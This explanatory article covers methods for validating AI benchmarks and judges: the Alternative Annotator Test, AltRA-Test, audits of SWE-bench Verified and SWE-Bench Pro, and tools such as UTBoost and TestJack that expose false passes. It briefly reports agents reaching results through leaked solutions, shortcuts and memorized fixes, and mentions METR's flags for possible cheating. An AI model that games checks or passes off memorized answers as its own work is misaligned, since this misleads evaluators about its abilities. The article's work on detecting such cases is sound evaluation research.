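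### The Alternative Annotator Test, step by step

Calderon and colleagues compare a judge with each member of a panel in turn, rather than with the majority label, to decide whether the judge is an acceptable substitute for another human rater. They recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 randomly sampled items. In the following invented study, experts A, B and C have each labelled the same 100 attempts.

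1. Leave out expert A. On each attempt, the judge's score is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same verdict as the judge. A's score is the share who gave the same verdict as A.
2. Find the share of attempts on which the judge's score is at least as high as A's, called ρᶠ, and the share on which A's is at least as high as the judge's, called ρʰ. Ties count towards both. If the judge scores higher on 8 attempts, A scores higher on 12 and they tie on 80, ρᶠ is 0.88 and ρʰ is 0.92.
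3. Test whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε. The margin ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. With ε = 0.15, a paired t-test gives t = −2.46 and a p-value of about 0.008, so the judge "wins" against A.
4. Repeat the comparison with B left out, then with C left out, and correct the three p-values for multiple testing.
5. Compute the winning rate ω, the share of experts against whom the judge won. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5, which on a panel of three means beating two of them. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold when the stakes are high.

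The correction can change the result. Suppose the p-values are 0.008 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.30 for C. Two are below the usual 0.05, so the judge would pass without a correction. The recommended Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure compares the smallest of three p-values with about 0.009 and the next with about 0.018. Only the comparison with A remains significant, so ω falls to one-third and the judge fails.

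The result depends just as much on the margin. With ε = 0.10 instead of 0.15, the p-value for A rises to about 0.09 and the judge no longer wins. Evaluators should therefore choose ε before seeing the results. A judge can also win while doing slightly worse than the expert. In this example, A matched the colleagues slightly more often than the judge did, but the judge won at ε = 0.15 because its shortfall was clearly smaller than the margin.

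Calderon and colleagues prefer to compare several judges by the average of ρᶠ over all the experts, because ω can take only four values with a panel of three. They interpret this average as the probability that the judge's label is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen expert. However, ties raise the average. The judge's 0.88 against A, for example, includes 80 attempts on which they tied.

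With pass-or-fail verdicts and a panel of three, if B and C disagree, the judge and A each match exactly one of them, and the result is a tie. Only attempts on which B and C agree can favour either the judge or A. The test therefore shows whether a judge departs from a consensus more often than a person does, but gives little information about how it handles the cases that divide experts.

A grader that passes everything can also win if most attempts are valid. Suppose that 95 of the 100 attempts are valid, B and C label all 100 correctly, and A mislabels two valid attempts. A does better than the grader on the five invalid attempts and worse on the two it mislabelled, a gap of 0.03, which is well within a margin of 0.15. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified procedure for such unbalanced labels, and an evaluator can guard against the problem by reporting the false-pass rate alongside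 the test result.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on nine of the datasets. This shows that substitution is often possible, but not that a typical judge would pass, because they tried many combinations on each dataset.

### AltRA-Test: different experts for different attempts

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label every item. That is often impractical when an expert takes an hour to read each attempt, and many published datasets don't record who gave which label. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected, 11 didn't meet the requirement. Their AltRA-Test only requires several human labels for each item, no matter who gave them.

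The test measures what happens to the agreement within a panel when the judge takes one person's place:

1. Draw a random sample of attempts with replacement, as many as there are in the dataset, and draw three human labels for each.
2. Make a copy in which the judge's verdict replaces one of the three labels on each attempt.
3. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel (R_h) and for the mixed panel (R_m).
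4. Compute R_m − R_h + ε, where the margin ε is 0.1 × (1 − R_h).
5. Repeat the process many times. The judge passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

The margin allows disagreement to grow by at most a tenth. If R_h is 0.60, the mixed panel's agreement can fall to 0.56, but if R_h is 0.90, it can fall only to 0.89. For panels larger than three, Omar and colleagues shrink the margin in proportion, because replacing one label then has less effect.

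This makes the test strict on tasks where people agree closely. On Flickr8k-Expert, in which experts rate captions for photographs, human agreement was 0.87 and the margin allowed a fall to about 0.857. The best judge's mixed panel reached 0.85, so no judge passed. On the restaurant reviews of CEBaB, human agreement was lower, at 0.72, but every judge raised it to between 0.77 and 0.79, so all of them passed.

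Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings (35%) with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the best prompt for each judge, the number rose to 95 (47%), although choosing the prompt after seeing the results favours the judge. The outcome depended more on the dataset than on the judge, so a pass on one task is poor evidence that the judge would pass on another.

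Omar and colleagues tested their method in simulations where they knew the right labels. With 200 items, the method accepted 98% of the simulated judges that were more accurate than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better judges. These simulations used four labels. A pass-or-fail grader uses only two, which requires more items, so 100 may be too few.

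Real data rarely come with known answers, but the image dataset CIFAR-10H does, and its human labellers were right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least as accurate as the labellers, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence for the method, though it comes from one dataset of everyday images, where people make few mistakes.

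When people barely agree with each other, the test becomes too easy to pass. A simulated judge that gave random labels began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and reporting the level of human agreement alongside every result.

Pooling the labels can also hide a minority's views, as a majority vote does. In DICES-350, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, Omar and colleagues divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed when tested against all the raters. Of these, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. The same method would work for professional specialties if at least three people from each specialty had labelled each attempt.

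### A panel that is wrong

Neither test shows that the human panel is right. Suppose the shop's policy excludes cancelled orders, but all three experts overlook this and accept 47.90. A judge that makes the same mistake agrees with them perfectly, while one that applies the policy correctly lowers the panel's agreement and may fail. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a judge shares with the human raters.

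Shared errors are plausible because the same things can mislead people and models, such as a confident closing message. In one simulation, Omar and colleagues gave the humans and the judge a shared bias, and the test still accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. But that result covers only the kind of bias they simulated, and a careful panel that lacked a key fact would pose a different problem. Known-answer tests help because the correct verdict on a planted error doesn't depend on a vote.

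The tests also measure the judge only against the people on the panel. If those raters are tired or underqualified, a judge that matches them can pass even though it may be unfit to grade professional work. A pass supports using the judge in place of another rater from the same pool, but the evaluator still has to show that the pool was qualified.

### The checks behind HealthBench, PaperBench and GDPval

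Three benchmarks that OpenAI published in 2025 compared their model judges with experts, but they reported the results in different ways.

| Benchmark | What the check covered | Judge against humans | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians' verdicts on whether chatbot answers met medical criteria | Macro F1 of 0.71 (GPT-4.1) | The judge beat the average physician in five of seven themes |
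| PaperBench | JudgeEval: human-graded attempts to replicate five research papers | F1 of 0.83 (o3-mini) | One set of human grades served as the truth |
| GDPval | Experts' comparisons of two pieces of professional work | 66% agreement | 71% agreement between experts |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The 0.71 and the 0.83 don't show that PaperBench has the better judge, because the measures, the tasks and the mix of valid and invalid work all differ.

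HealthBench scored each physician by comparing their verdicts with those of colleagues, much as the Alternative Annotator Test does. Compared with those scores, the judge's modest 0.71 is more reassuring. The comparison supports using the judge in place of a typical physician from that group, but it also shows that physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. Where they disagreed, a high score from the judge can't establish that the answer was medically sound.

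PaperBench's rubrics break each replication into many small requirements, and the judge marks each one. JudgeEval contains many of these verdicts, but they come from only five papers, so one confusing codebase could affect hundreds of verdicts. JudgeEval uses the human grades as ground truth, so its F1 score can't distinguish the judge's errors from a human grader's mistakes.

In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and decide which is better or call it a tie. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, a gap of five percentage points. If ties are rare, though, choosing at random would give about 50% agreement. The experts were then 21 points above chance and the grader was 16 points above it, or about three-quarters as far.

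## How are failed attempts reviewed for fairness?

Comparing a grader with experts shows how often it is wrong, but not why it marked a particular attempt as failed. Someone has to read the transcript to find out whether the system made a mistake or the fault lay in the instructions, the environment or the grader. Anthropic's standard is that failures should "seem fair", meaning it is clear what the system got wrong and why.

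### A procedure for reviewing a failure

Suppose an agent saves 47.90 in the shop task and fails. A reviewer could work through the case like this:

1. Start with the tasks that no system passes, because defects are most common there.
2. Read the instruction and the attempt, and judge the answer before looking at the tests or the stored value. The instruction asks for the mean order value, and 47.90 is the mean of every order in the file, so the answer looks right.
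3. Find the exact check that failed. Here it is the comparison with 48.37, the mean without cancelled orders.
4. Ask whether a competent person could have known about the requirement. If a note beside the data said that the shop leaves out cancelled orders, the fail would be fair. There is no such note.
5. Label the cause as the system's own mistake, the instructions, the environment, the grading logic or an edge case. Here it is the instructions.
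6. Have a second reviewer repeat steps 2 to 5 without seeing the first reviewer's label.
7. Repair the task or remove it.
8. Regrade every system, including those that passed.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because a hidden requirement tends to look obvious once the reviewer has seen it. For the last step, the evaluator can run the recorded attempts through the new grader if only the grader changed. If the instruction changed, the agents have to try again because their old attempts followed the old instruction.

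### Tasks that no system passes

Anthropic says that when a frontier model passes none of 100 trials, the task is most often broken. An agent with a 5% chance of passing each trial would fail all 100 only 0.6% of the time, so zero passes is strong evidence that the agent has almost no chance of passing. But that result doesn't distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one.

On SWE-bench Verified, defects seem to be concentrated in tasks that no top submission solves. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look for tests that demand more than the task description states. The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved. A zero success rate is weaker evidence of a defect on a new benchmark designed to exceed current abilities.

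Several failures together are more informative than one. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks, recommends running trials in batches of five and looking for what the failures share. It treats the same wrong answer from several agents as a warning sign. If five agents all save 47.90, they have probably read the instruction in the same reasonable way. But they would also all save 47.90 if the instruction did exclude cancelled orders and all five overlooked it. The guide therefore also suggests checking whether the agents failed at the point the task's author expected to be difficult.

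### What a competent person could have known

Reviewers need a shared standard for step 4, or one will excuse what another counts as a mistake. Aggarwal and Hu ask their reviewers to picture competent developers who work on the project and have read the task description, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The tests are fair if every correct fix these developers might reasonably write would pass. The reviewer sorts the tests' requirements into three groups: those stated in the description, those that follow from convention or existing code, and those left open. A fail is unfair if it rests on a requirement that was left open.

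Reviewers take a project's conventions into account so that they don't excuse every failure. If all the other functions in a project raise the same error for bad input, it is fair to test whether a new function does too.

In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, a user reported that a date selector crashed when it received a very large year. To pass the tests, the repaired selector must return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't in the user's report. Returning the submitted values would also stop the crash and would match how the selector already handles other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the tests.

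Sometimes a task's instructions contradict its test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specified a single space where the hidden test required two, so an agent could pass only by disobeying the instructions.

Reviewers can support a judgement that a test is unfair by showing that it rejects an alternative solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) did this in an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks. For every suspect check, a coding agent wrote a fix that followed the task description but differed from the reference solution in the suspect detail, then ran the tests on it. The audit found tests that reject valid work in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%. Two families of models both upheld the verdict on 963 of these tasks and disagreed on the other 128. Running the tests shows whether they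 reject the alternative fix, but someone still has to judge whether that fix is correct.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by reviewing tasks from the original SWE-bench for fairness. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any task that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 on either question.

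The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest. One faulty task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, concerned a setting that had no effect. The tests required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent never saw.

By February 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the tasks. It had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. If any engineer reported a problem, another team checked it.

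| Main defect | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, as in the pylint task | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, as in the sympy task | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any material defect | 59.4% | 82 |

Using a further team was sensible because false alarms add up when one objection is enough to flag a task. If each of six engineers wrongly objected to 5% of fair tasks, about 26% of fair tasks would receive at least one objection.

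The 82 defective tasks are 59.4% of the tasks that o3 found hard and 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500. The true share of defective tasks in the benchmark could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests accept at least one kind of solution, but they may still reject others.

Even 16.4% of tasks being defective is enough to make comparisons between the best systems unreliable. A system that solved every sound task and failed all 82 defective ones would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

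Many defects got past three reviewers who could each veto a task, which could happen even if each reviewer caught most defects. If each independently missed 40% of defects, all three would miss 6.4%. The 2024 screening dealt with more than a thousand tasks that had something wrong with them, so that miss rate would leave dozens of defective tasks in the final set. The best open-source agent that OpenAI tested with GPT-4o solved only 33.2% of the new benchmark, so a failed attempt also gave the 2024 reviewers little reason to suspect a particular task.

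### Unfair tasks that a model passes

A task can be unfair even if some system has passed it, because an agent can reach the accepted answer for reasons unrelated to the instruction. On average, the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified still solved 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged, compared with 88% of the others.

Some of these passes are probably lucky guesses or the result of shared habits. Aggarwal and Hu describe four tasks that nearly all the top submissions pass even though the tests require a detail that the description doesn't specify, such as an exact error message. They suggest that agents generally make the choice the tests require. A person with different habits might choose differently.

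Other passes may come from memory. The code and release notes of the projects behind SWE-bench are public, so they are probably in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 already knew about the parameter. In its reasoning, it mentioned that edit_only "maybe" arrived around version 4.1 or 4.2, and it then added the parameter.

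OpenAI then tested how much of the tasks models had memorized. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This shows that they had been trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show that memorization explains all 31 of GPT-5.2's passes. OpenAI quotes the model's reasoning for only one of those passes.

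An unfair test can reverse a ranking if some models saw the original fix during training, because a model that remembers the fix passes where an equally able one working only from the description fails. When a few agents pass a task and many fail, the reviewer should therefore check where the passing agents got the disputed detail. If it appears in neither the instruction nor the project's files, the passes don't make the task fair.

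### SWE-Bench Pro and its two groups of reviewers

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks also come from the history of software projects but are longer. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

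An automated filter first read the instructions, tests and attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed those 286 separately:

- AI agents examined each task several times. They could run tests and read the project's code, which helped them to tell real gaps in the instructions from ones that the surrounding code would fill. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement, and this route found 200 broken tasks.
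- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the gold patch before they could consult the filter's analysis or a transcript. They found 249 broken tasks.

The procedure kept the machine's assessment from influencing the engineers, but hindsight could still bias them because they saw the tests and the gold patch from the start. OpenAI also did not mix in unflagged tasks, so there is no way to tell how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken. They may also have been more suspicious of a task because they knew a filter had already flagged it.

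The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). Such tests let incomplete work pass, but they don't cause unfair fails. Excluding these tasks lowers the engineers' total from 249 to about 180 and the agents' from 200 to about 170, which brings the two totals much closer.

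The groups also differed over the kind of defect. The Decoder reports that they agreed in 74% of cases, but OpenAI's figure refers to the categories the agents had assigned. The engineers more often gave a task several labels. They may have found more faults or just been less willing to choose a single label.

Some models evidently passed unfair tasks here as well. The top system scored 80.3%, which means it failed 144 tasks. If 170 tasks had unfair instructions or tests, it must have passed at least 26 of them.

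### The tasks that the filter did not flag

Engineers reviewed only the 286 flagged tasks, and the other 445 counted as sound by default. If the engineers were right about the flagged tasks, the 249 broken tasks they found are a minimum, because the filter may have missed others. If 10% of the unflagged tasks were broken, there would be about 45 more, and the share of broken tasks would rise from 34% to 40%.

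Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged tasks would have given a better estimate of how many were defective. If the engineers had reviewed 60 and found no defects, they could have used the rule of three to estimate that fewer than about 5% of the unflagged tasks, or 22, were defective. With five engineers reviewing each task, this would have added 300 reviews to the 1,430 they had already done.

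The benchmark's makers later found that filters can miss many tasks with incomplete instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI, describes a revision of the benchmark that ended with two automated audits and a final review of the whole set. The audits flagged 200 tasks. The final review then added missing requirements to the instructions of 94 further tasks, at least 77 of which neither audit had flagged. Some of these additions may have been precautions, since the team did not show that each omission had caused a valid answer to fail. OpenAI's filter worked differently, so its miss rate can't be inferred from this result.

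In one of the two audits, the team ran four agent set-ups on every task, and a language model read each failed attempt and attributed the failure to either the system or the task. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the other audit had missed when it compared the instructions with the tests and gold patch. In one of these tasks, agents had to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two set-ups did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample" because the gold patch removes the ".app" ending. A reviewer could easily overlook such a small difference without seeing the failed attempts.

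### How the audits of SWE-Bench Pro compare

The revision by Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). Of those 480, 223 needed only changes to grading files, such as running the relevant tests instead of the project's entire test suite. A better comparison with OpenAI's 30% would count only tasks whose instructions or tests could cause valid work to fail.

| Audit | What the reviewers examined | Tasks unfair to valid work |
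|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 286 flagged tasks | About 170 (23%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 tasks | About 180 (25%) |
| Dan and colleagues | All 731 tasks | 156 (21%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 tasks, from the text alone | 258 (35%) |

The OpenAI rows exclude tasks whose main problem was weak tests. The row for Dan and colleagues counts unstated requirements and contradictions but excludes faults in the grading set-up, some of which also cause correct work to fail.

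Aggarwal and Hu, of Purdue University, had no stake in the benchmark, but their higher figure of 35% is harder to interpret. Their models saw the description and the tests but not the project's code, so they could have mistaken a local convention for a hidden requirement. On tasks whose status was already known, the models wrongly flagged only 4% of the fair ones. Those were SWE-bench Verified tasks that human annotators had approved and nearly every top agent had solved, so the error rate may be higher on less clear-cut tasks. The models also missed 22% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that another team had repaired because their tests were too narrow, so the 35% figure could be too low or too high.

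The benchmark's makers had an interest in defending it, yet their count is close to OpenAI's. Their 23 engineers also rejected 45 of the 200 flags, most often because the instruction had been wrongly flagged as giving away the solution. It seems safe to conclude that at least a fifth of the original tasks could fail valid work. The two audits may not have picked out the same tasks, though, so a list of the tasks they agree on would be better evidence than the totals.

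VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge each attempt. The benchmark's tests rejected 24% of the solutions judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong. The 24% is a share of correct attempts, while the figures in the table are shares of tasks, so the resemblance is partly a coincidence. With only 30 tasks, a few bad ones could have changed the 24% considerably.

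### Repairing tasks and scoring the systems again

A reviewer who finds an unfair task can change the instruction, change the tests or drop the task. Dan and colleagues wanted the instruction to state every behaviour that the hidden tests check, without revealing how the gold patch produces it. They dropped a task if its tests depended on how the original developers happened to write the fix, because stating that requirement would have given away the solution. They also refused to rewrite a correct instruction to match a wrong test.

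A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then solved each revised task from the new text. The team kept a revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This check is much stricter than asking whether the new wording looks clear, and it is partly why the engineers' work took 404 hours.

Automated repairs often fail such checks. In the SWE-Gym audit, a repair added the missing requirement to the instruction. The repair then had to pass a check, using two models, that it leaked nothing about the solution, and the task had to pass the whole audit again. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 succeeded.

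Loosening the tests risks accepting wrong solutions. Aggarwal and Hu had a model relax the excessive requirements in flagged SWE-bench Verified tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches (proposed code changes) that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, which would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions. But when they forced the model to loosen tests for tasks it had no reason to change, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks also passed. Some of the newly accepted patches are probably wrong, so the gains are best treated as an upper estimate.

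Scores on a repaired benchmark aren't directly comparable with scores on the original. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, compared with an earlier record of 80.3%. The new instructions give agents more information than the old ones did, and the worst tasks have been removed. The increase therefore combines the effects of fairer grading, easier tasks and a newer model.

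Regrading matters most when a defect affects some systems more than others. For example, some METR tasks penalised models such as Claude for stopping at the score stated in the instructions. A reviewer who read the transcripts would have seen that these models failed because they followed the instructions, even though their low scores looked like a lack of ability.

In January 2026, METR revised its tasks on a larger scale, removing 15 of its 170 tasks, updating 53 and adding 73 (METR, 2026). METR says it generally removed or updated tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or they were easy to pass without doing the intended work. Forty of the updates changed the task's definition, and the other 13 changed only the estimate of how long a person would need.

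METR then scored 14 of its 33 models again. Some of the others were no longer available to the public, and some were too weak to affect the trend. Its estimate of the length of task that GPT-5 can complete half the time rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes can't be attributed to the repairs alone, because METR added tasks and changed its evaluation software at the same time.

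Repairs also continue during ordinary use. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each new model six times on every task and restarts runs when the software breaks or a task needs fixing. Before the main runs, METR looks for spurious failures on a small separate set of tasks and adjusts the agent's scaffold. Several people later review the runs flagged as possible cheating and decide whether to change their scores. These flags pick out suspicious passes, so an unfair fail in the main runs is more likely to go unnoticed.

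## Why must passing attempts be reviewed as well?

Reviewers who read only failed attempts can only change fails to passes, so every correction raises the score. Suppose a grader passes 60 of 100 attempts, fails the other 40, and is wrong about ten in each group. The true success rate is 60%, made up of the 50 correct passes and the ten false fails, but correcting only the false fails would raise the score to 70%.

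| Attempts reviewed | Score after correction |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Only the fails | 70% |
| Only the passes | 50% |
| Both | 60% |

The grader's original score was right because its wrong passes and wrong fails cancelled out. Reviewing only the fails correctly changed the wrong ones to passes but left the wrong passes in place, so the score became too high.

A small sample of passes is enough to reveal a problem of this size. If a reviewer picks 20 of the 60 passes at random, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of the ten false passes will be among them. A false pass is harder to recognise than an unfair fail, though, because no failed check shows the reviewer where to look. Kapoor's one-sided regrading of CORE-Bench could not catch the shortcuts that Nadgir and colleagues later found.

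### How a wrong attempt passes

Tests may cover only part of what the task requires. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data, but the project's test covers only the case where both x and y have gaps. One agent's fix removes the gaps from x and y separately, then stops with an error if the two lists have different lengths. It passes the test but fails when only x has a gap.

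A system can also pass by guessing when there are few possible answers. If it guesses on 40 tasks with four options each, it will get about ten right. In other cases, it can find the answer in the environment, such as in an old report that gives the shop's mean as 48.37. It can also use a shortcut to satisfy the check without doing the task.

CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations and found several cases of both leaked solutions and shortcuts. People confirmed each successful case it reported. CAISI says the risk is greater for agents than for chatbots because an agent that can run code has many more ways to reach a result the evaluator didn't intend.

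A stricter check of the answer won't catch a lucky guess or a copied number, because both are correct answers. Someone has to look at how the system reached the answer. The seaborn fix, by contrast, looks reasonable in a transcript and fails only when someone runs it on the right data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise says that reading transcripts can't compensate for tests that accept wrong behaviour, and that extra tests can't show whether a model merely remembered the right answer.

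### How weak tests are strengthened

Suppose we ask an agent for a script that computes the mean value of the orders in any file, leaving out cancelled ones. The benchmark's only test file contains no cancelled orders, so a script that ignores cancellations passes. An evaluator could strengthen the test in four steps:

1. Generate new inputs, such as a file with cancelled orders and a file with no orders at all.
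2. Run the reference solution and the agent's script on both files. With cancelled orders, the reference solution gives 48.37 and the agent's script gives 47.90. For the empty file, the reference solution gives 0 and the agent's script reports that there are no orders.
3. Keep only the tests that the instruction justifies. The file with cancelled orders stays. The empty file goes, because nobody told the agent what to do with one.
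4. Regrade every attempt that had passed.

An evaluator who skips step 3 replaces false passes with false fails. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, partly by making faulty versions of each gold patch and adding tests that detect them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), *SWE-ABS* then inspected all 500 tasks and found that 53, about one in ten, had new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the gold patch and so could reject valid work. It revised or removed those tests before regrading 11,041 patches that had passed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.8%), and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

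### EvalPlus and faulty reference solutions

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, applied this method to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with fewer than ten tests each on average. In one problem, a function has to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a type that doesn't preserve order. The original tests were too simple to expose the mistake.

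Their tool, EvalPlus, had ChatGPT read each reference solution and suggest about 30 difficult inputs. EvalPlus then made small changes to these, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it had about a thousand more. For 83 of the problems, the team also wrote rules for what counts as a valid input, such as "n must be positive", so that no program would fail on data it was never meant to handle. The number of tests per problem rose about eightyfold, to an average of 764.

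Nearly all of the 26 models' scores fell. GPT-4's score dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, and two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it. Most of the added tests were redundant, since a selection of about 16 per problem lowered scores almost as much.

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, or 11%. One was supposed to check dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. If the team had trusted it, the new tests would have failed every program that handled that date correctly. They found such defects by comparing the reference solutions with ones they wrote themselves, so a second solution is useful here as well.

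### UTBoost and the program that reads the test results

Strengthening tests is harder in SWE-bench, where a task involves a whole software project. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o find the files, functions and lines where a new test belonged and then write the test. If the gold patch and an agent's patch behaved differently on the new test, two team members reviewed it and both patches, and agreed on whether the original tests were inadequate.

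Twenty-six tasks in SWE-bench Verified were found to have inadequate tests. OpenAI's earlier screening had looked for tests that reject valid solutions, not for tests that accept wrong ones. Reviewing only failed attempts has much the same limitation, because it can't reveal wrong solutions that passed.

Yu and colleagues identified 169 wrong patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The new tests exposed 92 of them. With a small overlap, 79 had passed because of faults in the parser, the program that reads test results from a log. For example, when a test's entry ran over two lines, the parser could mistake a comment for the test's name. More thorough tests would not have fixed this kind of fault.

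The corrections changed 11 of the 45 leaderboard positions. The top two agents' scores fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to 53.6% each. These are minimum corrections, because the method needs at least one passing patch to compare with the gold patch and relies on GPT-4o to generate a revealing test.

### TestJack's audit of 4,487 passes

UTBoost and SWE-ABS write one set of tests for each task. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TESTJACK* that such tests catch only the mistakes the test writers expect. Their tool instead examines each passing attempt and writes tests for its suspected faults.

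In TestJack, an auditing agent built on GPT-5.5 works with three copies of the project, one with the attempt, one with the reference solution and one with no changes. It divides the instruction into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover. It also looks for new code that those tests never run. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the attempt and pass on the reference solution. A second agent then decides whether the instruction requires the behaviour that the test checks. TestJack rejects the attempt if the second agent accepts at least one test.

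Yao and colleagues ran this procedure on every passing attempt by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models in their collection, which covers five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Passes audited | Rejected | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 13 | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 2 | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% | 16.5% |
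| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| All | 1,359 | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% | 33.2% |

The overall rejection rate of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the rejections. TestJack rejected 18.6% of passes on the other four benchmarks combined. DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because its developers wrote the tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from software projects. The low rate on SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to memorization. OpenAI found that models could reproduce some of that benchmark's original fixes, and a memorized fix would agree with the reference solution on new tests too.

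One rejected attempt shows how little an official test can cover. A SWE-Bench Pro task asked for changes to Navidrome, a music server, so that it would store the locations of each album's images in a new database column. The benchmark ran one test, which checked that the server could find an image file in a folder. The agent's patch passed although it never created the column, and so had nowhere to store what it found. Navidrome's own database tests fail on this patch with an error about the missing column, but the benchmark doesn't run them. (OpenAI's reviewers also found tests in SWE-Bench Pro that check too little.)

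False passes are much rarer where the original tests were designed to catch wrong answers. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 repaired programs to the judge of the contest site LeetCode, which runs a full set of hidden tests. The programs had passed tests drawn from programming contests but differed from the reference solution. The judge rejected only four (1.9%).

### Checking TestJack's own tests

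Anyone can rerun TestJack's tests, so there is little doubt that a rejected attempt behaves differently from the reference solution. Deciding whether the instruction required the reference solution's behaviour takes judgement, which TestJack leaves to models. The reviewing agent must judge each test against the instruction alone and reject any test that demands more. Yao and colleagues report no human check of the agent's decisions, even on a sample, so the 34.4% figure has no measured error rate.

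The hardest requirements to judge are those the instruction only implies. If most models with passing attempts at a task usually skip such a requirement, TestJack treats the instruction as at fault and doesn't reject the attempts for it. One DeepSWE task was to add alerts to a monitoring program, which had to announce a recovery after a set number of successful checks. When two were required, the reference solution reset its counter before the announcement and reported 0, whereas all seven attempts reported 2. Excusing the attempts seems right, because the instruction doesn't specify when to reset the counter.

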